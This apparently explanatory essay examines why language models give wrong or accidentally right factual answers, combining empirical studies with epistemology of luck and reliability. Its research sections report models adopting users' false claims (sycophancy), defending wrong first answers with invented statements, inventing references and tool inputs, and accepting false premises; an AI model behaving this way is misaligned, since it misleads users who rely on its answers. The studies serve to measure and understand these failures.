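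The larger version of BERT gave matching answers for 61% of the pairs of wordings, even though it only had to choose from a list of possible answers. It got 66% of the facts right in at least one wording but only 30% in every wording. Part of this gap arises because each kind of fact had nearly nine wordings on average, and a model that is unsure will probably get at least one right and one wrong. Consistency doesn't prove knowledge, since a program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent but was right only about 23% of the time.

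Wording seems to matter less for recent models. WikiProfile has two versions of each question, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more casual. In one pair, "three former members of Friends Again" becomes "the three guys from Friends Again". Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between the two versions, covering 13 models with and without thinking, and found no significant difference.

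Calderon and colleagues compared how many questions a model passed in each wording, not whether it passed the same ones. The totals would match if a model passed 80 of 100 questions in each wording, even if it passed only 60 of them in both. The researchers also corrected strictly for running so many tests, so an ordinary comparison of two percentages could miss a difference of less than about five points. But GPT-5 passed both direct questions for about 83% of the facts it had encoded, so the two wordings could have produced different results for at most about 17%.

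### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing text or data. The researchers wrote 15 natural versions of the prompt for each task and estimated how difficult people would expect each question to be.

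Models trained to follow instructions were right more often than base models and less sensitive to wording, but some sensitivity remained at all levels of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but answers "3913 + 92 =" correctly. Such a model can do the sum, so its error doesn't come from a gap in what it has learned.

The models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, but few were reliable even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it was nearly perfect on the easier science questions.

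Someone who trusted a model on easy questions and checked only the hard ones would therefore have missed errors. But a question that is easy for people can be hard for a model for reasons other than missing facts. One of the easy anagrams was "efe", which a model may process as a single token rather than as three letters. The geography questions asked for the largest city within a certain distance of another city, which requires combining several facts. These results don't show that the models would also have failed on simple facts such as national capitals.

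Zhou and colleagues also used a measure much like Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, and it was higher for instruction-trained models. Part of the increase comes from these models having learned to answer at all, because the researchers counted a base model's output as avoidance if it wasn't an answer. In a separate study, people who checked the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers, even on many questions they considered easy.

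These models are now old, and none of them used tools or extended thinking. The study is better evidence of how instruction training changed models from that period than of how often current models fail on easy questions.

### Brevity, false premises and impossible requests

An instruction to be brief can make a model less accurate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a set of tests from the AI-testing company Giskard, compared neutral instructions with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". The questions were in English, French and Spanish, and some were based on satirical articles. A panel of three language models judged the answers. Instructions to be brief significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of 17 models, by up to 20%.

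One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. The question has a false premise, since the plan came from a satirical source. In an example of a bad answer, the model names Italy, cites Le Monde and describes a confidential agreement between the Italian and French leaders.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the explanation needed to reject a false claim. When a question asks for a country, the shortest reply is a country's name, whereas a correction has to explain what is wrong with the question. On this account, the instruction to be brief changes what the model asserts. But a shorter answer also involves less computation, which might make recall harder. Researchers could separate these explanations by letting a model think at length before giving a brief answer. If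 the errors disappeared, the limit on the final answer's length wouldn't be the cause.

Models can still answer ordinary questions correctly when asked to be brief. Calderon and colleagues also asked for short replies containing only the answer, and the strongest models answered most of their questions correctly. But some models shorten their responses much more than others when given the same instruction. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for brief answers shortened large models' responses by 60% but small models' by only 15%. Comparing models' accuracy under such an instruction therefore partly measures how closely each model follows it.

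Newer models don't always handle false premises better. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* reports no consistent improvement on its hallucination tests, which include questions that contain a false claim. Giskard sells testing services for AI systems, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Some prompts contain a condition that the model can't meet with anything it has stored. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked models for journal articles in computer science, a field that publishes much of its work at conferences. Models without reasoning tended to list real conference papers instead. Reasoning models did this less often, partly because they altered known facts to fit the request in 11–13% of cases, for instance by presenting a NeurIPS conference paper as an IEEE journal article. They also invented 11–12% of their references entirely, compared with 6–9% for the models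 without reasoning.

In these cases, the prompt required a journal, and the model supplied the wrong one alongside the right title. The error can look like incomplete recall, but it supports the view that models tend to give an answer that fits the prompt over a true one. However, the models without reasoning usually kept the facts and broke the rule, so not all language models respond to an impossible request this way.

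### Claims that the user makes

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy". For factual questions, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as changing an answer in response to the user's opinion.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models on common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and false medical claims, introducing the same claims in tones ranging from "Could it be true that" to "I firmly believe that". A more confident tone made 10 of the models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%. According to Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Meta's Llama were resistant to this effect. *SWAY* (2026) cites other researchers who found more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more still when the statements were in the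 first person.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that human raters prefer agreement, so training on their ratings teaches models to agree with users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that models treat a user's claim as information but give it too much weight. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They then added a claim that a particular wrong option was right and varied who made it.

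The models adopted users' false claims, but they adopted the same claims far more often when the prompt attributed them to an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's option.

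Changing an answer in this way can be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives its own answer a probability of *c*. A source that is right with probability *r* supports the other answer. If the source's errors are independent of the model's, the odds that the source is right become

(1 − c)/c × r/(1 − r)

A prompt may include a source that contradicts an answer the model holds with 90% confidence. If the source is right 95% of the time, its answer has a probability of about 68%, and the model should switch to it. If the source is right only 60% of the time, that probability is about 14%, and the model should keep its own answer. A model that has stored the right answer and weighs the evidence well can therefore still give a false one.

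The results for Anthropic's two models suggest that neither weighs the evidence well. The table shows how often each model switched to a position that conflicted with its first answer. For half of the questions in this comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim supplied the right one.

| Model | Position came from the user | Position came from a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
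| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that distinguished well between weak and strong evidence would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second. Claude Opus 5 rejected most unsupported claims, but also most well-supported ones. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every claim from a credible source and most claims from users. A test of sycophancy alone would make Claude Opus 5 look clearly better than Claude Sonnet 5.

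Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the reader. They told a model either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that a model flatters whoever is reading, but it doesn't rule out training on ratings as the cause, because such training could have taught a model to give users' claims too much weight even when the user can't see the answer. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have reduced any attempt to please.

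These experiments show that when a model had first answered a question correctly, its later errors on that question weren't gaps in knowledge, unless the first answer was a lucky guess. The models also responded to how well supported a claim appeared to be, so they weren't simply agreeing with the prompt. There is no obvious reason why a process wholly indifferent to truth would do this. However, a model could learn this response from text alone, since writers usually repeat what textbooks say more readily than what a stranger says.

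### Early errors that later text defends

A model's own words become part of the prompt for everything it writes next. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens when the first words are wrong. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

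The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, then explained their answer, often with false statements. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and when the researchers asked separately, GPT-4 answered that 13 isn't a factor of 9677. Overall, in a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of such false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

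Zhang and colleagues explain this in two steps. A transformer can't finish testing whether a large number is prime before it produces its first token, so its first word is partly a guess. It then continues the text in a way that fits the guess, because people who write "No" usually go on to defend it, and the model imitates them.

A simple tendency to answer "No" could explain the high recognition rate for the prime numbers, where GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" to the original question and correctly answered "No" to the check. It can't explain the high rates for the senators and flights, where the original error was "Yes". The low overall accuracy, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, is less informative because all the questions in a set had the same correct answer, so any general preference for "Yes" or "No" would strongly affect the score.

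Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated the errors on questions about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved a false statement that it could identify as false when shown it separately. Step-by-step thinking helps because the model commits to an answer later, but an error in the thinking can have the same effect as committing too early.

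Snowballing shows that the order in which a model writes can add errors it would otherwise avoid. This is consistent with the lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derive, which applies to any order of writing.

Long answers by more recent models show a related pattern. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how the share of false claims changed from the start of an answer to the end, and concluded that bigger models are less reliable. The table gives his results for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on questions that call for long factual answers. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

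| Parameters | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The relative rise in errors is greater for larger models partly because they start with so few. At the end of an answer, the largest model is still much more accurate than the smallest, and the middle model has the greatest rise in percentage points. It is therefore misleading to describe the larger models as "less reliable" based on these results.

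Chakrabarti's comparison of neighbouring claims is better evidence of snowballing. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio was 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, where about 29% of claims were false after a true claim and about 50% after a false one.

Some errors may cluster because an answer moves from well-known facts about a person to obscure ones, without one error causing another. Chakrabarti controlled for differences between topics by looking only at answers that contained both true and false claims, but difficulty can still vary within an answer. He also changed the model's token probabilities after an error, which reduced later false claims by 35–74%. But he used a stronger model to choose which tokens to suppress, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

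False claims that follow other false claims are also harder to detect, because the model's repeated answers agree with one another more even though they are still wrong. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, was 28–34% lower for these later claims than for the first false claim in a series.

### Documents and lookup tools

A supplied document can help with facts that the model never stored or that it stored but can't recall. In a test by Moayeri and colleagues, web search greatly reduced one model's errors on national statistics. The answer then depends on the quality of the source and on how the model uses it.

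Shapira and colleagues found that a false source can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly. In one version of their experiment, the model called a lookup tool that returned a false answer, and this was among the most effective ways to change the model's answer. Most models were nearly as likely to change their answer when a user merely reported that the tool had returned the false one. These results don't show how often search misleads models in practice, because the researchers made every answer from the tool false in this part of the study.

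Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept claims from credible sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. This effect was closely correlated with the reduction in sycophancy, at 0.87 for the four leading models. In open models, the researchers removed a tiny set of parameters that supported sycophancy. This left most other abilities intact but weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources. Developers who make a model less likely to agree with users may therefore also make it less likely to use a document that would correct its errors.

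Errors can also occur before a tool returns anything. When Le Jeune and colleagues gave models requests that left out information a tool needed, the models tended to invent the missing value instead of refraining from calling the tool. Another task was to find Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, with a tool that accepted only coordinates. In the example answer, the model supplied coordinates about 260 kilometres from the town, so even a tool that worked perfectly would search the wrong place.

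## When a correct answer is an accident

Hicks and colleagues write that ChatGPT tracks the truth only "incidentally". They could mean that truth wasn't the goal of its training, or that its correct answers are right by luck. Only luck would make a correct answer an accident. Philosophers use the term epistemic luck for cases where a belief or answer is true only by accident, given how someone arrived at it.

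### True, justified and lucky

Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) challenged this definition with two short cases. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has always owned one and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks a city at random and concludes, "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona." He is justified in believing this because it follows from his well-supported belief about the Ford. But the Ford is a rental, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.

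Luck in finding evidence is different from luck in being right. A detective may come across a suspect's DNA by chance and still learn who was at the scene. Similarly, a page with someone's birthday may have ended up in a model's training text by pure chance, but a model that learned the date from that page isn't right by accident. A correct answer is an accident if it is true by luck, given what the model had to go on. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of luck beyond this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, some count the similar situations in which the belief would have been false, while others ask whether the outcome was under the person's control.

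In a hypothetical example, a model gives two correct answers. When asked for the capital of Germany, it answers "Berlin" in 998 of 1,000 samples. When asked for the birthday of an obscure man whom its training text never mentions, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and happens to give the right one, 12 October.

### Reliability, safety and aptness

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation tend to produce errors, while perception and memory mostly produce truths. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. The process can make some errors, and he set no minimum success rate. By this test, the answer "Berlin" is justified but the birthday is not.

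Goldman also noted that memory can't turn a false belief into a true one. He therefore judged memory by how often it gives truths when it starts from truths, and he required the original belief to be justified too. This helps answer the objection that a model would have repeated a falsehood if its training text had been wrong, since the same is true of anyone who learned a fact from a textbook. But because the original belief must be justified, a model can perfectly recall a date from one careless web page and still be right only by luck. This isn't the case for Germany's capital, which appears in many independent sources.

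Duncan Pritchard's test, which philosophers call safety, is whether a belief could easily have been false. In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a clock at noon and correctly believes it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If they had looked a few minutes sooner, their belief about the time would have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* defines a belief as safe, in one version, if it stays true in most similar situations, and in all very similar ones, where the person forms it in the same way.

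Applied carelessly, this definition doesn't count the model's correct answer about the birthday as an accident. The man could not easily have been born on another day, so the statement "he was born on 12 October" could not easily have been false. But the model could easily have given a different date, which would have been false. A broken calculator that shows random numbers raises the same difficulty, because it might display 156 for 12 × 13, which is true in every possible situation. Pritchard's remedy is to consider whether the same method could easily have produced false beliefs in other statements. *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that mathematical truths remain a problem for him, but the remedy works for birthdays, since 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

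On a strict reading, even "Berlin" is unsafe, because the model answered wrongly in two samples out of 1,000 and a different random draw is a very small change. Pritchard accepts a similar result for lotteries, where the belief that a ticket will lose is unsafe however many tickets there are. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) replies that his approach has no advantage over one based on probabilities. For language models, researchers can at least measure the probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the rare wrong answers to the Berlin question, but the birthday would still be a guess.

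*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) summarises Ernest Sosa's distinction between "apt" performances, which succeed through competence, and merely accurate ones, which succeed by luck. A model can be consistently right by luck. Suppose a web page misprints someone's birthday, 12 October, as 21 October, and the model swaps the digits when it stores the date. It will give the right birthday every time, but only because the two errors cancel out.

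Chacón Sartori argues that language models can be accurate without being apt, meaning correct through competence. In one of his experiments, a model's advice made a program run faster, but not for the reason the model gave. He calls this luck. That conclusion seems hasty, because he also suggests that such advice works when the training text contains sound rules of thumb. A mechanic who follows a sound rule but explains it wrongly still succeeds through competence. His experiments also concerned software settings rather than the recall of facts.

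The answer "Berlin" is correct by accident if the model guessed the city rather than recalled it. Evidence from internal states suggests that recalling and guessing can be different computations, even though the model predicts the next token in both cases.

### Five definitions of knowledge for a language model

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models in *Defining Knowledge*. They treat a model as believing a statement if it gives the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. The last two columns of the table apply their definitions to the two answers.

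| Knowledge as | What a model needs besides a true answer | "Berlin" | The guessed birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in the answer and all that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | Yes, if its other answers fit | No |
| Justified true belief | High confidence, plus sound reasoning or a source in the training text | Yes, if it has either | No |
| A basic state, with no further analysis | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Yes, if there is such a bank | No, unless every output counts |
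| Intellectual virtue | High confidence that comes only from aiming at truth | Disputed | No |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | High confidence in the answer and its relevant consequences, most of which are true | Yes, if its related answers are mostly right | No |

The birthday answer doesn't count as knowledge, mainly because the model has no more confidence in 12 October than in any other date. Crispin Sartwell, whose work is the basis for the true-belief definition, similarly excludes lucky guesses because he doesn't consider a guess a belief. This argument works less well for models that post-training has made overconfident. A model might put 95% probability on an unsupported date and, when asked, give the star sign that matches it. If the date happened to be right, the guess could count as knowledge under the true-belief definition.

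The definitions can also disagree about a single correct answer. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. These answers contradict one another, so under the strict definition of knowledge as true belief, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. Under the definition based on predictions it does, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of most mammals. It also has a justified true belief, since it could explain step by step which features of mammals platypuses have. The true-belief definition seems too strict here, because plenty of people would give the same three answers and few of us would conclude that they had guessed about the platypus.

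The virtue definition comes closest to what Hicks and colleagues have in mind. It requires that the cause of the model's belief be "motivated only by truthfulness". If this condition is taken literally, no answer from a program that predicts text could meet it, so "Berlin" would fail along with the birthday. But Fierro and colleagues also suggest testing for virtue by finding out whether the model used a mechanism for recalling facts or one for guessing, and "Berlin" could pass that test.

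In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with the virtue definition of knowledge. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. The two groups also rated some of the definitions differently, so part of their disagreement about language models is probably about what "know" means.

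### Checking for accidents

Three checks can help to tell a recalled fact from a lucky guess.

| Check | Capital of Germany | Obscure man's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question 1,000 times | "Berlin" 998 times | Right about three times |
| Reword the question | "Berlin" in nearly every wording | The date often changes |
| Ask similar questions | Right about nearly every other capital | Right about one obscure person in 365 |

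Each check can mislead if used alone. Resampling can't expose a guess at temperature zero, because the model gives the same answer every time. Rewording the prompt can be too strict a test. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but a more roundabout sentence with "Hamburg". The second answer is wrong, but it doesn't show that the first was a guess.

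Asking similar questions is the best way to detect a default answer that a model gives consistently. For example, a model might answer "Canterbury" whenever it is asked where a Kentish clerk was born. If the clerk did come from Canterbury, the model passes the first two checks, rewording the question and sampling more answers. Asking about other clerks reveals the problem, because most of them were born elsewhere.

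Another method, which Fierro and colleagues report from work by Biran and others, is to remove a crucial part of the question. If a model still answers "Canterbury" when the prompt mentions only "a parish clerk in Kent", the clerk's name contributed nothing. If it answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, but not when the country is removed, it used the information that makes the answer right.

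### Which process is reliable?

Similar questions are useful only if we can say which questions are similar. This is a version of the generality problem in philosophy. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe someone who looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree. The process that produced her belief can be described as vision, as judging trees by the shape of their leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. These types of process differ greatly in reliability. An event that happens only once has no success rate of its own, so a theory like Goldman's needs a rule for choosing which type of process counts. Without one, they argue, the theory is "radically incomplete".

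Suppose someone asks a language model 1,000 questions. Of these, 600 are about well-known facts such as capitals, and the model gets 99.5% of them right. The other 400 ask for the birthdays of obscure people, and the model guesses, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time. It will get about 597 of the well-known facts and one of the birthdays right, for an overall accuracy of about 60%. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would have the same overall accuracy, but it would be much less reliable on the well-known facts and much more reliable on the birthdays.

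The reliability of the process behind each of our two correct answers depends on how we describe it:

| "The process" | Success rate behind "Berlin" | Success rate behind the lucky birthday |
|---|---|---|
| The model answering all 1,000 questions | 60% | 60% |
| The model answering this kind of question | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| The model answering this exact prompt at temperature zero | 100% | 100% |

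The broadest and narrowest descriptions of the process both hide the difference between the two answers. At temperature zero, a model that happens to guess the right birthday will repeat it every time, which makes the guess look perfectly reliable. Goldman noticed that a very narrow type of process can be perfectly reliable for no good reason.

One response is to require reliability both on the particular fact and across a wider range of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* attributes this approach to a 1986 book by Goldman. Requiring both excludes the repeated guess, but we still have to decide how wide the range should be.

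Goldman also suggested in 1979 that the relevant processes should work on any subject matter. Otherwise, "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would count as a reliable process if the Pope were infallible. This requirement would also rule out "the model answering questions about capitals". But researchers can group a model's answers by how consistently it gives them, without mentioning their subject. "Answers that appear in at least 95% of samples, across several wordings" would include Berlin and facts about chemistry and football, but not the birthday. Researchers can identify these answers without checking whether they are true, and then measure how many are.

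Conee and Feldman would probably reject this solution. The 95% cut-off is arbitrary, and the group would include misconceptions that the model repeats consistently. They also argue that we can't use science to pick out a single type, because the same brain event is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual one. Similarly, when a model answers "Berlin", it is predicting a token and may also be recalling a capital. Hicks and colleagues describe every answer at the broadest level, as next-token prediction. That description is accurate, but we don't have to measure reliability at that level, and doing so discards the information that distinguishes the two answers.

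### Incidental truth and coincidental truth

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and the truth of its answer is incidental to that objective. But it is no coincidence that the model correctly answers "Berlin", because people wrote "Berlin" for a reason connected with the facts, and the model learned it from them. Similarly, a tree's rings record its age only as a by-product of how it grows, but in a climate with regular seasons, it is no coincidence that an 80-year-old tree has 80 rings.

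A model that developers rewarded for correct answers can also be right by accident, as when it correctly guesses a birthday. So we can't tell from the training objective whether a particular answer is an accident, and we can't use the objective to show that correct answers in general are accidents.

We can estimate how many of them are. Suppose a model can recall the answers to a share *k* of some set of questions, always gets those right, and guesses the rest with a chance *g* of success. The share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is

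(1 − k)g ÷ [k + (1 − k)g]

| Share of answers the model can recall | Birthdays (g = 1/365) | Yes-or-no questions (g = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 98% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 5% |

The claim that correct answers are accidental is close to the truth for some sets of questions and badly wrong for others. If a model can recall only 1% of birthdays and guesses the rest, most of its correct answers still come from recall, because guessed birthdays are so rarely right. If it knows the answers to half of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, a third of its correct answers are accidents. Educated guesses have success rates between these two. If a model could recall the birthplaces of 1% of Kentish clerks and guess the rest with a 9% chance of success, about 90% of its correct answers would be lucky.

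### What a user can tell

A sceptic can accept all this about the model and still question whether its user knows the answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a well-known case in which Jones looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes and thinks, "That is a barn." He is right, and his eyesight is fine, but philosophers usually deny that he knows it, because he could easily have thought the same about a fake. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Germany and reads "Berlin" in a chatbot's reply is in a similar position, because the chatbot would have stated the guessed birthday just as confidently and the user would have believed that too.

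How much this matters depends on whether a person must be able to tell a good method from a bad one. Robert Nozick thought they must. On his view, the user has only one method, believing what the model writes, and in the example above it is right 60% of the time. Pritchard disagrees, because people can be mistaken about which method they are using. Goldman also allows that a belief can be justified even if the person doesn't know that it is. On their views, the user might learn from the answer "Berlin" without being able to explain why it deserved more trust than the birthday.

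*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) also supports the sceptic. Hila accepts that language models can reliably pass on information that people have already justified, and compares this to what Sosa calls animal knowledge, which is reliable but comes without a grasp of the reasons. Models lack reflective knowledge, so their users are responsible for evaluating them as sources. A user who accepts every answer without evaluating the model neglects that responsibility, even when the answers are right.

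This is a good reason not to rely on unchecked answers, but it doesn't make "Berlin" an accident, just as the surrounding fakes don't make Jones's barn a fake. The user can also check an answer by asking the question several times. If a model guesses evenly among 365 dates, the chance that three separate attempts all give the same date is about 1 in 133,000. Real guesses tend to favour certain dates, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with even guessing. The check would have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it would miss a misconception that the model repeats consistently.
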